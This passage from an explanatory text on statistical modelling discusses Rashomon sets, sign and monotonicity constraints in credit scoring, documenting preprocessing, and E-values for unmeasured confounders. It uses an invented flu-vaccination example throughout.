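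The records do not include income, which probably also matters. The researchers therefore imagine fixing the missing features at each of their possible values, which gives a separate model for each value. These models predict worse for the population as a whole, so the Rashomon set must be wider to include them all. The analyst has to supply a limit on their error rate. The best tree was wrong in 29% of cases, and with a limit of 32%, the set already included trees that did not need the External Risk Estimate.

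Donnelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that other, more understandable features could easily replace the score. A range that reaches zero means the analysis can't rule out such a replacement, but nobody has found one.

Such ranges widen quickly in the vaccination data. Among models that use only vaccination and have a mean squared error at most 1% above the best, the coefficient runs from −0.040 to +0.061. Vaccination status predicts flu so poorly that accuracy hardly limits its coefficient. The true formula for high-risk people, 0.20 − 0.08V, has an error 23% above the best when applied to everyone. A set of models wide enough to include it allows coefficients from about −0.20 to +0.25, even if models that estimate negative risks are excluded. That range contains the true effect, but it is too wide to determine whether the vaccine protects anyone.

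### Forbidding unexpected signs

Developers can also rule out unwelcome explanations before training. A sign constraint prevents a coefficient from being positive, or from being negative. A monotonicity constraint allows a curve or a set of bands only to rise, or only to fall.

Such constraints suit credit scoring, where a lender has to justify each refusal. Suppose the default rate is 2% for borrowers with no missed payments, 6% for those with one, 5% for those with two and 9% for those with more. A scorecard that follows these figures gives an applicant with one missed payment fewer points than an applicant with two. If the lender refuses the first applicant, it may have to explain that missing another payment would have improved her score. A monotonicity constraint gives the two middle groups the same value, which is 5.5% if they contain equal numbers of borrowers.

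In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2026) amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and adds conditions for special-purpose credit programmes. None of these concerns the reasons for a refusal, so that duty appears unchanged.

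Constraints work well against errors caused by chance differences between samples. In the earlier example, where two features had a correlation of 0.95, the coefficient could be 0.11 in one sample and −0.09 in another. If experts know that the true value is positive, constraining the coefficient's sign prevents the second result without more data.

They work badly when a feature is missing. Suppose a developer knows that flu vaccines do not cause flu and forbids a positive coefficient in the model without the risk indicator. Least squares would choose +0.011, and the nearest permitted value is zero, so the model becomes

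estimated risk = 0.063

for everyone. The vaccine now seems useless, although it cuts each person's risk by 40%. The constraint can't produce the −0.031 of the larger model because the data it would need are not there. It also removes the odd sign that might have led someone to look for a confounder. Accuracy gives no warning either, since the mean squared error rises by only about 0.04%. In the model that includes risk status, the same constraint changes nothing, because the coefficient is already negative.

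A constraint can also override a correct coefficient. In Spanos's example, flats with more rooms generally cost more, but among flats of the same area, those with more rooms cost slightly less. A developer who expects rooms to add value might forbid a negative coefficient for rooms. That coefficient would then be zero, and the coefficient of area would fall from 0.833 to 0.7. The developer's expectation was about flats in general, but the coefficient compares flats of the same area. Experts who set constraints need to think about flats of the same area, and that comparison is much harder to judge from experience.

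Developers can avoid much of this damage by fitting the model without constraints first. If a coefficient then has the wrong sign and a large t-value, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developer should look for a missing feature or a coding error before forcing the sign. The negative asthma term in the pneumonia model was useful because people could see it. Choosing a model with acceptable signs from a Rashomon set can hide a problem in the data, just as a constraint can.

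### Recording the features and the coding

Better labels would prevent many misreadings without any new method. For example, "Vaccination: −0.031" could mean several things. A full label would describe it as the difference in the estimated probability of flu between vaccinated and unvaccinated people with the same risk status, from a least-squares model whose only features are vaccination and risk status. It would also include the definition of high risk used in the records and whether the figure is a total or a direct effect.

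The record should also cover the preprocessing: units, baseline categories, the values features are centred on, the boundaries of any bands, the values used to fill in missing data, and any scaling done before a penalty is applied. With this information, a reader can undo any recoding that left the predictions unchanged.

Westreich and Greenland give similar advice for models that multiply features. In a model that multiplies HIV status by age and by smoking, they centre age at 40, for the same reason as in the salt example. They also measure age in decades instead of years, and smoking in packs a day instead of cigarettes. In the smaller units, a product's coefficient can look negligible even when the effect of HIV varies a lot between people.

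A label only helps readers who understand it, and it cannot restore information the developer has discarded. Still, it takes little effort to add, and without it nobody can tell whether two conflicting coefficients come from different people, features or codings.

### Confounders nobody measured

A causal diagram can include a confounder that nobody recorded, but the model can't adjust for it directly. Every model in a specification curve or a Rashomon set may lack the same confounder. Researchers can only ask how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the result.

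One measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An unmeasured confounder could completely explain away the association only if it had a risk ratio of at least E with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond what the recorded features account for. In the income study, Inoue and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.27, for an E-value of 1.86. The E-value for the lower end of the 95% interval is only 1.21, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

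They also calculated Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, which measures a confounder's strength by the share of variance it explains. A confounder would have to explain 7.6% of the remaining variation in both income and death to remove the estimated effect. By this measure, even a confounder three times as strong as sex would not be enough. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show whether childhood illness, for example, is a stronger confounder than that.

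We can check the calculation in the invented flu population because we know the confounder. If we leave out the risk indicator, vaccinated people have 1.18 times the flu risk of unvaccinated people, and the E-value is 1.64. High risk is about seven times as common among vaccinated people and multiplies the risk of flu by four, so it is strong enough to explain the apparent harm and reverse it. A researcher whose records lack risk status could calculate the E-value but would need another source for the other two figures, such as a survey of who gets vaccinated or a doctor who knows the patients.
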